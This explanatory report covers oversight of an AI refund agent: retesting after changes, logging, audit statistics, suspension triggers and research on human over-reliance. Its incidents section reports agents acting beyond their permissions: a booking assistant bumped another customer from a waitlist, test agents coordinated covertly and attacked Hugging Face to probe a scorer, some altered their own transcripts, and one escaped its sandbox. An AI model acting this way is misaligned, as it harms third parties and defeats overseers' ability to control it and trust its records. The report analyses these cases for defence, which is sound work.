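The supplier may replace the model while the agent is still being evaluated. Agentic Trust's *Perspective*, a summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, describes a rule that any change to the underlying model restarts the agent's evaluation. This is cautious, but it may make the upper levels unreachable. An agent needs at least 14 weeks to get from Intern to Principal, so it would never reach Principal if the model changed every three months.

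The retailer can keep part of its evidence. The payment rules, the test cases and the measurements of how many errors clerks catch don't depend on the model, so they remain valid. But the count of clean refunds goes back to zero, and the retailer loses any evidence that the agent's confidence figures are accurate. It can run the new model on the 7,500 saved cases and look only at the decisions that changed. If 30 did, a clerk can read them in an hour. This comparison recovers most of the old evidence about honest customers. It provides no evidence about fraudsters, who will look for the new model's own weaknesses, so the retailer needs to repeat its tests with planted instructions and write some new ones. Until the comparison and the tests are finished, the limit should go back to $200.

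Smaller changes invalidate less of the agent's record. A new rule for gift cards affects only orders with gift cards, but a new tool affects more than it may seem to because the agent can combine it with the tools it already has. AWS reruns its tests after every change to an agent's instructions, configuration or tools, which is a sensible default when the tests take little time and money. None of this works if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone. The retailer should ask for a contract that requires notice of model changes, and should record the model version with every refund. Otherwise, nobody can tell how many of the 7,500 refunds came from the current model.

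## Detecting trouble and taking access away

The refund agent has now passed its tests, built up a record and earned a $400 limit on plain returns. But the model, the customers or the fraudsters' methods may have changed since that evidence was collected. Someone has to notice such changes and be able to take the agent's access away.

### When evidence goes out of date

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. A carefully graded test of last year's model is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this year's model. Evidence can also stop applying even if the agent hasn't changed. Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its evaluation under certain market conditions. If prices start to swing far more widely, the old results are still accurate, but they no longer justify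 letting the agent trade alone.

| What changed | What the old evidence no longer establishes | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent's error rate and conduct | Replay saved cases, read the decisions that changed, and repeat the tests with planted instructions |
| Instructions | Decisions under the edited rule, and perhaps under others | The whole test set, since an edit to one rule can change how the agent reads another |
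| Tool | The blast radius | Trace what a customer's message could make the new tool do, alone or combined with the old ones |
| Memory | That one case can't affect the next | Run the same complaints with the memory empty and full, and ask about customers from earlier cases |
| User group | The error rate, because the mix of cases is different | A shadow trial on the new group, such as business customers |
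| Attackers | How often planted instructions fail | New attacks, written by someone who knows the latest methods |

Software can spot a new model, tool or set of instructions by comparing version numbers, but a new user group is easier to miss. If the marketing team launches a student discount, the complaints the agent receives change within a week, even though nobody has edited the agent. Attackers give no notice, so the retailer should repeat those tests on a schedule, perhaps monthly.

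Agents that learn as they work are the hardest to keep track of. Shajari points out that an agent can rewrite its own memory, skills or instructions while its identity and credentials stay the same, and argues that its old permissions shouldn't automatically carry over. The refund agent avoids this problem because it keeps nothing between cases.

Many changes don't require retesting an agent. A fall in an account balance may limit what a trading agent can buy without affecting the evidence about how well it trades. Likewise, the retailer doesn't need to retest its agent when the warehouse changes its opening hours.

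### What to log

The permission sheet already requires a log of every request, including refused ones, and who made it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest also recording which tools an agent used, what information it retrieved, its reasoning, and any change to its identity or privileges. They also suggest flagging cases where an agent's actions differ from its stated intention. If an agent records a refund for a shirt but issues one for a coat, software can catch the mismatch without a clerk reading the case.

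The retailer should also add what happened afterwards, such as a complaint or a returned parcel that turned out to be empty, because some errors only become visible then.

Old logs let a company search for trouble that nobody was looking for at the time. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in July and August. It found three incidents in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. Two affected companies hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

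### How soon an audit notices

Suppose the agent's error rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. Every fortnight, a clerk audits 100 refunds chosen at random, which takes a little over three hours. The chance that those 100 include at least one error is:

**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

If the agent handled every refund, it would issue about 1,920 in that fortnight, and about 19 would be wrong. If it handled only plain returns, 11 or 12 would be wrong. Either way, there is a 37% chance that the audit finds no errors, assuming the clerk never overlooks one. If the clerk catches only 80% of errors, the chance of finding at least one drops from 63% to 55%.

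Finding one error doesn't prove that anything has changed, because about one audit in ten would include an error even at the old rate. A stricter rule for raising the alarm reduces false alarms but catches real changes later or misses more of them.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 0.1% | Chance of an alarm at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one error in the latest 100 cases | 10% | 63% |
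| At least two errors in the latest 100 | 0.5% | 26% |
| At least three errors in the latest 500 | 1.4% | 88%, after ten weeks at the new rate |

The retailer could use the most sensitive rule but respond to a single error by checking another 300 refunds, which takes ten hours. The chance that those 300 include two or more errors is 80% at the higher error rate, but only 4% at the old rate.

Spreading the audits out also helps. Auditing seven refunds a day takes about as much work as auditing 100 once a fortnight, but it finds the first error after about 14 days on average, compared with 22. If the agent handled every refund, it would make about 20 errors before an audit caught one, compared with about 30.

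A clerk should also check cases that are more likely to go wrong, such as refunds above $200 or the first 50 under a new rule. The retailer has to count these separately, or they will make the agent look worse than it is.

Nineteen bad refunds at $20 each cost the retailer $380, so it can accept finding them in an audit two weeks later. The same audit would be too slow for catching a thief, who could take $5,000 a day.

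### Events that should cut access at once

Software can react to some events before anyone reads the log. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For refunds, the rules might look like this.

| Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| The agent asks for another customer's order, and the order system refuses | Close the case and pass it to a clerk |
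| Five such refusals within an hour | Stop the agent's payments and alert its owner |
| The model version changes without notice | Stop payments until someone has run the retest |
| The log stops, or its totals differ from the payment company's | Stop payments |
| Money reaches a card other than the original, or the agent opens another customer's order | Suspend the agent and cancel its tokens |
| The agent changes its own permissions or its log | Suspend the agent and cancel its tokens |

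A refused request means a limit worked. If one refusal suspended the agent, anybody could shut down refunds by planting an instruction in a complaint. Five such complaints would still stop payments under these rules, but the harm would be a longer queue. Money sent to the wrong card is much more serious because it should have been impossible. The retailer then knows that one of its limits has failed, and has little reason to assume the others are working.

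The retailer can tolerate many false alarms. A day's suspension sends 82 plain returns back to the clerks, which costs about $68. If a real alarm means that a thief would otherwise take the full $5,000 that day, suspension is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 1.4%. An alarm that was wrong 98 times in 100 would still be worth acting on. The people on duty might stop acting on it, though, which is a good reason to have software make the initial suspension.

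### Tying permissions to current evidence

Two designs from November 2026 would adjust an agent's permissions automatically as the evidence changes. In Shajari's design, a responsible person sets an upper limit on what the agent may do, and software works out how much of that authority the current evidence supports.

For refunds, the ceiling might be $400. That limit depends on the claim that the agent gets fewer than 1 in 290 of the larger returns wrong. The evidence for the claim is a test of 1,830 old returns, which applies to only one version of the model. The software records these dependencies. When the supplier replaces the model, the test no longer applies, so the software withdraws the claim and lowers the limit to $200, as the retailer's policy requires. If the new model passes the test, the limit goes back to $400. It can go higher only if the manager raises the ceiling.

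Lowering a limit does not stop actions that the system has already authorised. Shajari therefore gives each change in the agent's authority a new number, called an epoch. Suppose a trading agent gets an order authorised under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, and epoch 42 begins. Before the order reaches the broker, the last piece of software it passes through compares the two numbers and rejects it. The retailer's payment software, which already rechecks permissions before each refund, could also compare epochs.

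The design depends on someone having recorded the right links. If nobody noted that the agent's error rate depends on who the customers are, a student discount won't trigger anything. Shajari acknowledges that finding missing links and unknown changes is an unsolved research problem. In scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker, the prototype cut and restored authority, ignored irrelevant changes and rejected outdated orders. This is evidence that the code follows its rules, but not that it would prevent losses in a real market.

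### Losing access faster than regaining it

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied a rule for moving an agent between levels of authority. Their policy, called TRAP, calculates a readiness score at regular intervals from three figures between 0 and 1:

**readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk**

The score corresponds to one of six levels, numbered 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. If the score falls by more than 0.10 from one interval to the next, the agent immediately drops to the level that matches its new score. To move up one level, it has to score at least 0.05 above the next boundary for three intervals in a row.

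Suppose the refund agent has a trust of 0.7, stability of 0.8 and risk of 0.2. Its score is 0.55, which puts it at level 3. A wave of fraud then lowers trust to 0.4 and stability to 0.65, and raises risk to 0.7. The score falls to about 0.26, and the agent drops straight to level 1 in one interval. To get back to level 3, it needs three intervals at 0.40 or above, then three more at 0.55 or above, so recovery takes at least six intervals.

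There are good reasons to treat removing access differently from restoring it. A single payment to the wrong card is enough to show that something has failed, but by the 3/*n* rule it takes 3,000 clean refunds to show that an agent's error rate is back below 1 in 1,000. Suspending an agent like this one needlessly also does much less harm than missing a theft, though the balance would be different for an agent whose sudden absence could hurt people.

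Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with other policies on 100 simulated histories. In each, conditions worsened after 40 intervals and began to improve after 60. When the decline was sudden, TRAP cut authority in the same interval. A symmetric rule, which needed three consecutive readings to raise or lower authority, took two intervals longer.

TRAP also gave agents their first promotion sooner after conditions improved, at 10.7 intervals on average compared with 17.1, even though it is meant to restore access slowly. This may be because the measure counts only the first step up, and an agent that has fallen further has a lower boundary to cross. A larger share of TRAP's first promotions also came while the trust figure was still below 0.60.

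TRAP's main weakness appeared when the same decline was gradual. When it was spread over 10 or 20 intervals, no single drop exceeded 0.10, so TRAP never cut the agent's authority. When it was spread over five, TRAP cut authority in only four of the 100 histories. Agents held more authority than their scores supported for 16 to 19 of the 20 bad intervals, compared with about ten under the symmetric rule. A fraud that spreads slowly from one customer to the next could get past TRAP this way. Shihab and colleagues suggest cutting authority whenever the score stays below a boundary, however slowly it got there, but they haven't tested this.

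They also warn that an agent's level is a poor guide to its present condition, because the level depends on the agent's history. In one of their examples, two agents with identical figures end up at level 0 and level 3.

Nobody has run TRAP with a real agent. A simulator produced the trust, stability and risk figures, and the levels don't correspond to any actual permissions. A retailer that wanted to use TRAP would first need a source for those figures. If the trust figure came from fortnightly audits, TRAP would react instantly to information up to two weeks old.

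### Three incidents

In August 2026, responding to an ABC News report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that had access to a gym's booking system and was booking classes for a user. Without approval, it made changes in the system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. It couldn't undo the removal. The directorate doesn't say how anyone noticed or whether anyone withdrew the assistant's access.

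The user may well have thought the assistant did a good job, since it got them what they asked for. But it harmed another customer, who couldn't see its log. A company that judges an agent by whether its users are satisfied could miss this kind of harm for months. Taking away the assistant's access wouldn't have put the other customer back on the list, so someone also has to repair the damage.

The second incident was far larger. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. The agents were allowed to attack software provided for the test and to install packages, but each was supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message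 board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the automated scorer worked.

The agents set up the message board on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, halted its cybersecurity evaluations, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. That was too late to stop the attack, which had wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators don't know why so many ended then.

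OpenAI's investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts, so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". The agents under test had also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsified parts. The retailer should therefore compare its agent's log with the payment company's statement, which the agent cannot edit. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* similarly concludes that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should be independent of one another.

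OpenAI noticed the third incident much faster. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the agent reached a public chatbot service. A monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. ChatGPT and its other public products kept running.

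Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, linked the pause to other incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. But OpenAI's own report gives the September incident as the reason. According to the report, the company's safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". That turned out to be false, so the argument failed for every model that relied on the same restrictions. This is why one fairly mild incident stopped so much work.

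TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported in its headline that a "kill switch failed". OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops the output if the system itself goes down. The retailer could copy this second safeguard by having its payment software refuse the agent's refunds whenever the log or monitoring is unavailable.

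The 35 seconds begin only once someone decides to intervene. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before staff knew there was a problem, and in July it took OpenAI eight days. 日本時事新聞 reports that training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so nobody has to read an alert first. At 20 refunds an hour, the retailer's agent could issue six in 18 minutes, worth at most $2,400.

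### What it costs to withdraw access

An 11-day suspension would leave the clerks about 900 plain returns to process, which would take 30 hours and cost about $750. The retailer can easily afford that, but it may not have enough clerks. When the agent took over plain returns, the clerks' refund work fell from 1,670 hours a year to about 670. If the retailer cut staff to match, a suspension would immediately give the remaining clerks two and a half times their usual refund work.

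The clerks may also be out of practice. Those hired since the launch may never have handled a plain return, and the others may remember last year's policy. The retailer could keep one plain return in 20 for the clerks, which would take them 50 hours a year for 1,500 returns and cost $1,250. It could also suspend the agent for a day in a quiet month and see what goes wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test their response procedures and to design agents that can lose some functions and keep others. The refund agent could lose its payment tool but still draft recommendations. That works for a faulty payment rule but is riskier if someone has found a way to manipulate the agent, because a clerk might accept a manipulated recommendation.

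When the queue grows, people will want the agent back, the head of customer service most of all. AI developers face similar pressure, because a company that pauses can fall behind those that don't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced an earlier pause in August, Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Yet Anthropic's review of its test records that summer found three incidents of its own, and 北京商报 reports that the company also suspended non-essential training. According to Condon, lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, while President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

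Pressure to restore access can do harm even before an incident, because a manager who expects a suspension to last for weeks will be slow to order one. Short suspensions with clear conditions for ending them are easier to order.

### What to show before restoring access

The retailer should write those conditions down before it needs them, and someone other than the head of customer service should decide whether the agent has met them. IANS reported that before ending its September pause, OpenAI had to verify that it had closed the gap and then do more adversarial testing of the system. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met these conditions, as with its release reviews. It also decided not to restart the training run in which the incident happened. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on task, although the old run had already penalised this kind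 of escape.

Suppose the retailer traces its agent's errors to a new model that counts the 30-day return window from the order date instead of the delivery date. The agent's owner should first be able to explain which refunds went wrong and why. The retailer then finds the other customers affected by the same mistake and corrects their refunds. After the fix, the agent has to handle the original failures correctly, along with new cases that involve dates in other ways, since someone could fix the known failures without fixing their cause. It also has to pass the whole test set again, in case the fix broke something else.

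Somebody has to judge any failures that remain, and may judge them too generously. When OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it gave a low-severity rating to the model's failed attempt to get into other employees' computing environments for no good reason. The attempt did no damage, but OpenAI had just suspended the model for ignoring restrictions and could have taken it more seriously. The retailer should have the failures graded by someone who doesn't want the agent back.

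OpenAI now argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The retailer can do something similar by revising its short safety case. If the old case assumed that the supplier would give notice of model changes, and the supplier didn't, the new case needs a different basis, such as software that stops payments when the version number changes.

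Access should then come back in steps, with the count of error-free refunds restarting at zero. The agent first recommends refunds while clerks decide them, until it has made 300 recommendations without an error. It can then pay refunds of up to $50, with a clerk checking each one the next day, until it has paid 3,000 without an error. This second step will take more than a month.

Sometimes nobody can find the cause, so nobody can show that a fix works. The retailer could still restore access that is limited enough for it to tolerate the same failure again. Refunds of up to $50 to the original card would probably qualify, but access to the full customer database would not.

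## Checking whether people trust the system too much or too little

The agent's limits, audits and alarms depend on people using them well. Clerks can make the approval step worthless by approving everything, or waste the time the agent was meant to save by rejecting good proposals. To tell which is happening, the retailer has to compare what clerks do when the agent is right with what they do when it is wrong. Asking them how much they trust the agent isn't enough, because people often rely on a system more or less than their opinion of it would suggest.

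### Two teams with the same acceptance rate

Suppose two teams of clerks each review 1,000 of the agent's proposals on disputed claims, and 50 of those proposals are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| All proposals accepted | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Correct proposals accepted | 890 of 950 (94%) | 855 of 950 (90%) |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 10 of 50 (20%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
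| Gap between the last two rates | 74 points | 0 points |

Both teams have the same override rate, but Team A catches 40 errors and Team B catches five. Team B could do as well by rejecting one proposal in ten at random. The last row gives a simple measure of how well a team tells good proposals from bad ones:

**discernment = share of correct proposals accepted − share of wrong proposals accepted**

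A team that accepts everything and a team that rejects everything both score zero, so the retailer needs to look at both shares as well as the gap. Accepting many wrong proposals is a sign of overtrust, and rejecting many correct ones is a sign of undertrust. Even Team A has some undertrust, since 60 of its 100 rejections were mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, warns that counting agreement with the AI can make mere compliance look like good judgement.

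A clerk who accepts a correct proposal might have made the same decision without the agent. To isolate the agent's influence, researchers ask people to decide first, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their minds. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians, who made 736 decisions on dermatology questions. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers and cited sources.

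That average hides cases where physicians trusted the AI too little or too much. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Ideally, both figures would be 100%. Accuracy still rose because the AI could correct a physician in 171 decisions and mislead one in only 48. A retailer that looked only at its overall error rate could likewise miss that its clerks were giving up good judgements.

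### Anthropic's study of experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looks at how people rely on agents in their work. It draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Others came from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. These agents covered more kinds of work, but Anthropic could analyse only their individual tool calls, using a random sample of 998,481.

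About 20% of the time, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action automatically approved. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work Claude does before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 in January.

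Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation in 11%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

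People seemed to be involved in 87% of the tool calls the customers' agents made on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Across all tasks, people seemed to be involved in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

The study covers only Anthropic's models, and one of them classified the data. The company's privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the underlying records. In validation tests, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound on how often people were involved. However, a customer's staff may have reviewed an agent's work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where programmers can run code to see whether it works. A clerk has no such test for whether a customer asking for a refund is honest.

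### Did users learn where to look, or did they relax?

Anthropic thinks experienced users replaced step-by-step approval with active monitoring, and cites their extra interruptions as evidence. These users might instead have become less careful. The interruptions are weaker evidence against this than they seem, because users supplied missing context or a correction in only 32% of them. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

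Longer turns could also explain the increase. If a user is equally likely to interrupt at any moment, making each turn 1.84 times as long would raise the interruption rate from 5% to 9%, with no change in attention. Experienced users may have longer turns. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. But expertise there means knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude.

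The rise in automatic approval may have other causes. People who reach 750 sessions have kept using the product, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Everyone also began with manual approval as the default, so some of the rise may come from users discovering a setting they would have preferred all along.

To separate the two readings, Anthropic would need to know which turns went wrong. Suppose 20 turns in every 1,000 do. New users interrupt 50 of the 1,000, including eight of the bad ones, and experienced users interrupt 90. If those 90 include 16 of the bad turns, the experienced users have become better at spotting errors. If they include only four, the users have become less watchful, even though they interrupt 9% of turns in both cases. The best data would come from following the same people over time, planting harmless errors in their sessions, and recording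 whether they stepped in before or after each error took effect.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The programmers fixed 28 of these 71 silent defects, or 39%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but people who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did. A sample of 36 could easily miss a modest benefit, but the result doesn't support the idea that using agents teaches people to supervise them.

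Anthropic's later study also found that users who knew the work better succeeded more often. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or above. The comparison is partly circular, because a model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude.

Overall, the evidence fits relaxation better than learning. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped permission prompts entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. But if people click through most prompts anyway, as the 97% approval rate and the experiment with paid testers suggest, users who switched to automatic approval may have lost little protection, because the prompts were barely working as a check.

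### Could models handle more autonomy?

Anthropic also claims a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models could already have worked more autonomously. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

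The comparison with METR is the weakest part of the argument. METR's five hours is the time a person would need for the task, while Claude's 42 minutes is its own running time, so a model could do a five-hour task in a 42-minute turn. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate in tests where failure harms nobody, and a retailer would need a higher success rate before letting an agent issue refunds.

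The internal figures are better evidence, but they can't show that people had been holding Claude back. Staff may have intervened less because Claude improved over those months. The later study is stronger evidence because the same product did more per instruction, and succeeded more often, for people who knew the subject. Many users were probably getting less from Claude than it could provide. But this suggests that Claude often needed a better-informed user, and removing people from the process wouldn't provide one. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make similar claims about unused capability, and all three companies sell AI.

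Other companies supervise their agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. We can't tell from the number of steps whether this is excessive caution or a sensible response to unreliable agents.

A better test would set a reliability target and measure how much human review an agent needs to meet it. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At those rates, choosing the one that needed less review would save the retailer 4,800 reviews a year on its 50,000 refunds, or 160 hours. Until someone publishes figures like these for Claude, its overhang remains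 plausible for work that is easy to check but unproven for other work.

### Feedback on whether the advice was right

Laboratory experiments can show what changes people's reliance, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments. In the third, 420 psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions and then got an AI assistant's advice on five of them. The assistant argued either for the correct answer on all of the first four or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, which the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, it always argued for a wrong answer.

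| Students who discussed the questions with the assistant | Persuaded on the fifth question after four correct answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the right answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the assistant that was always wrong as less accurate than the one that was always right, but followed both about equally often (89% and 90%). A survey of their opinions would have overstated how well their reliance matched the assistant's accuracy.

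The 67% reflects a drawback of feedback. Students who had learned that the assistant was reliable were more easily misled when it finally made a mistake. They had correctly learned how often it was right, but this didn't help them recognise when it was wrong. The model was instructed to persuade as effectively as possible, so an ordinary assistant would probably talk people out of a correct answer less often than these rates suggest. Refund clerks are worse off than the students in one respect, because they may never find out whether a payment they approved was correct.

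### Explanations and stated confidence

Explanations can lead people to follow an AI system's advice more often without helping them spot its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials. People relied on it appropriately 61.8% of the time when they saw only its overall advice, and 66.9% when they also saw explanations and more detailed advice. They were no better at telling right advice from wrong, but they followed more of both. This raised their score because most of the advice was right, and they would have scored 75% by following all of it.

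Separating the two kinds of advice makes it easier to tell whether people trust the system too much or too little. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often people switched to the AI's answer after reading a text explanation. In the physician study, Chanda and colleagues compared cases where a physician judged that at least one citation supported the AI's answer with cases where none did.

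| People and what they saw | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People new to AI, text explanation | 77% | 73% | 3 points |
| People with AI experience, text explanation | 51% | 37% | 14 points |
| Physicians, no supportive citation | 34% | 8% | 26 points |
| Physicians, at least one supportive citation | 77% | 65% | 12 points |

When a citation seemed to support the AI's answer, physicians switched answers more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and showed less discernment. In 15 of 23 cases where the AI was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, the physician gave up a correct answer. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. For the retailer, the risk is that a proposal quotes a genuine line of the returns policy that doesn't apply to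 the case.

Showing people how confident an AI is also tends to change how much of its advice they accept, but not to improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores led people to accept more of the recommendations the AI was sure about. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases the AI was unsure about. Hedged wording made people accept less advice overall, and it didn't improve accuracy either.

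Giving no answer may work better than giving a doubtful one. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on cases where the AI was inaccurate. They were right 63% of the time alone, 53% with the AI's advice, and 62% when the AI withheld its uncertain answers. However, the clinicians missed more true diagnoses when the AI withheld answers, so they may have read a missing answer as a sign that nothing was wrong. If the refund agent leaves a recommendation blank, the screen should make clear that the clerk has to decide from scratch.

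### What people do after they see a mistake

People can also become too wary. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and earned $0.50 if it succeeded. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate and cared only about average winnings would bid that rate times $0.50.

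| Failures seen in ten attempts | Bid that would match the record | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

People rightly bid less when the tool had failed more. But bids fell furthest below what the tool's record justified when the tool was most reliable, which suggests that people undertrusted the tool they had the most to gain from trusting. Some of the shortfall may come from people's dislike of gambling and from having to write their own instructions for the tool. No group saw a flawless tool, so the experiment can't show how much the first mistake lowered bids.

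*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) looked at what happened after an AI contradicted something a participant was nearly certain of and the participant barely changed their estimate. On the next task, people changed their estimate after the AI's advice in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. This evidence is only suggestive, because these disagreements mostly involved people who rarely changed their estimates anyway.

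A visible mistake can also make people check more carefully, but perhaps not for long. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some of the agent's code visibly failed its automatic checks. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 defects that the checks missed when these came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the order of the tasks may have contributed, but a retailer shouldn't expect one visible error to keep its clerks alert for a month.

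### Planted errors, experience and training

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

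Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole effect came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

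The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, and physicians without it might have lost even more. But a day of AI training isn't a good enough reason for a retailer to drop its other checks on clerks.

Confidence is no better as a safeguard. When programmers missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code four or five out of five in 79% of cases. The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

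### What organisations say about their own agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 70% said their organisation let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. 84% said they could see how AI systems reach data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. So at least 35% said they could see how AI systems get access but couldn't audit everything agents did. At least 21%, and possibly many more, had dropped approvals and also lacked a full audit trail.

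Sixty-two percent of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before putting the right safeguards in place. Most thought limiting access mattered more than predicting every threat, but only about a quarter named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls.

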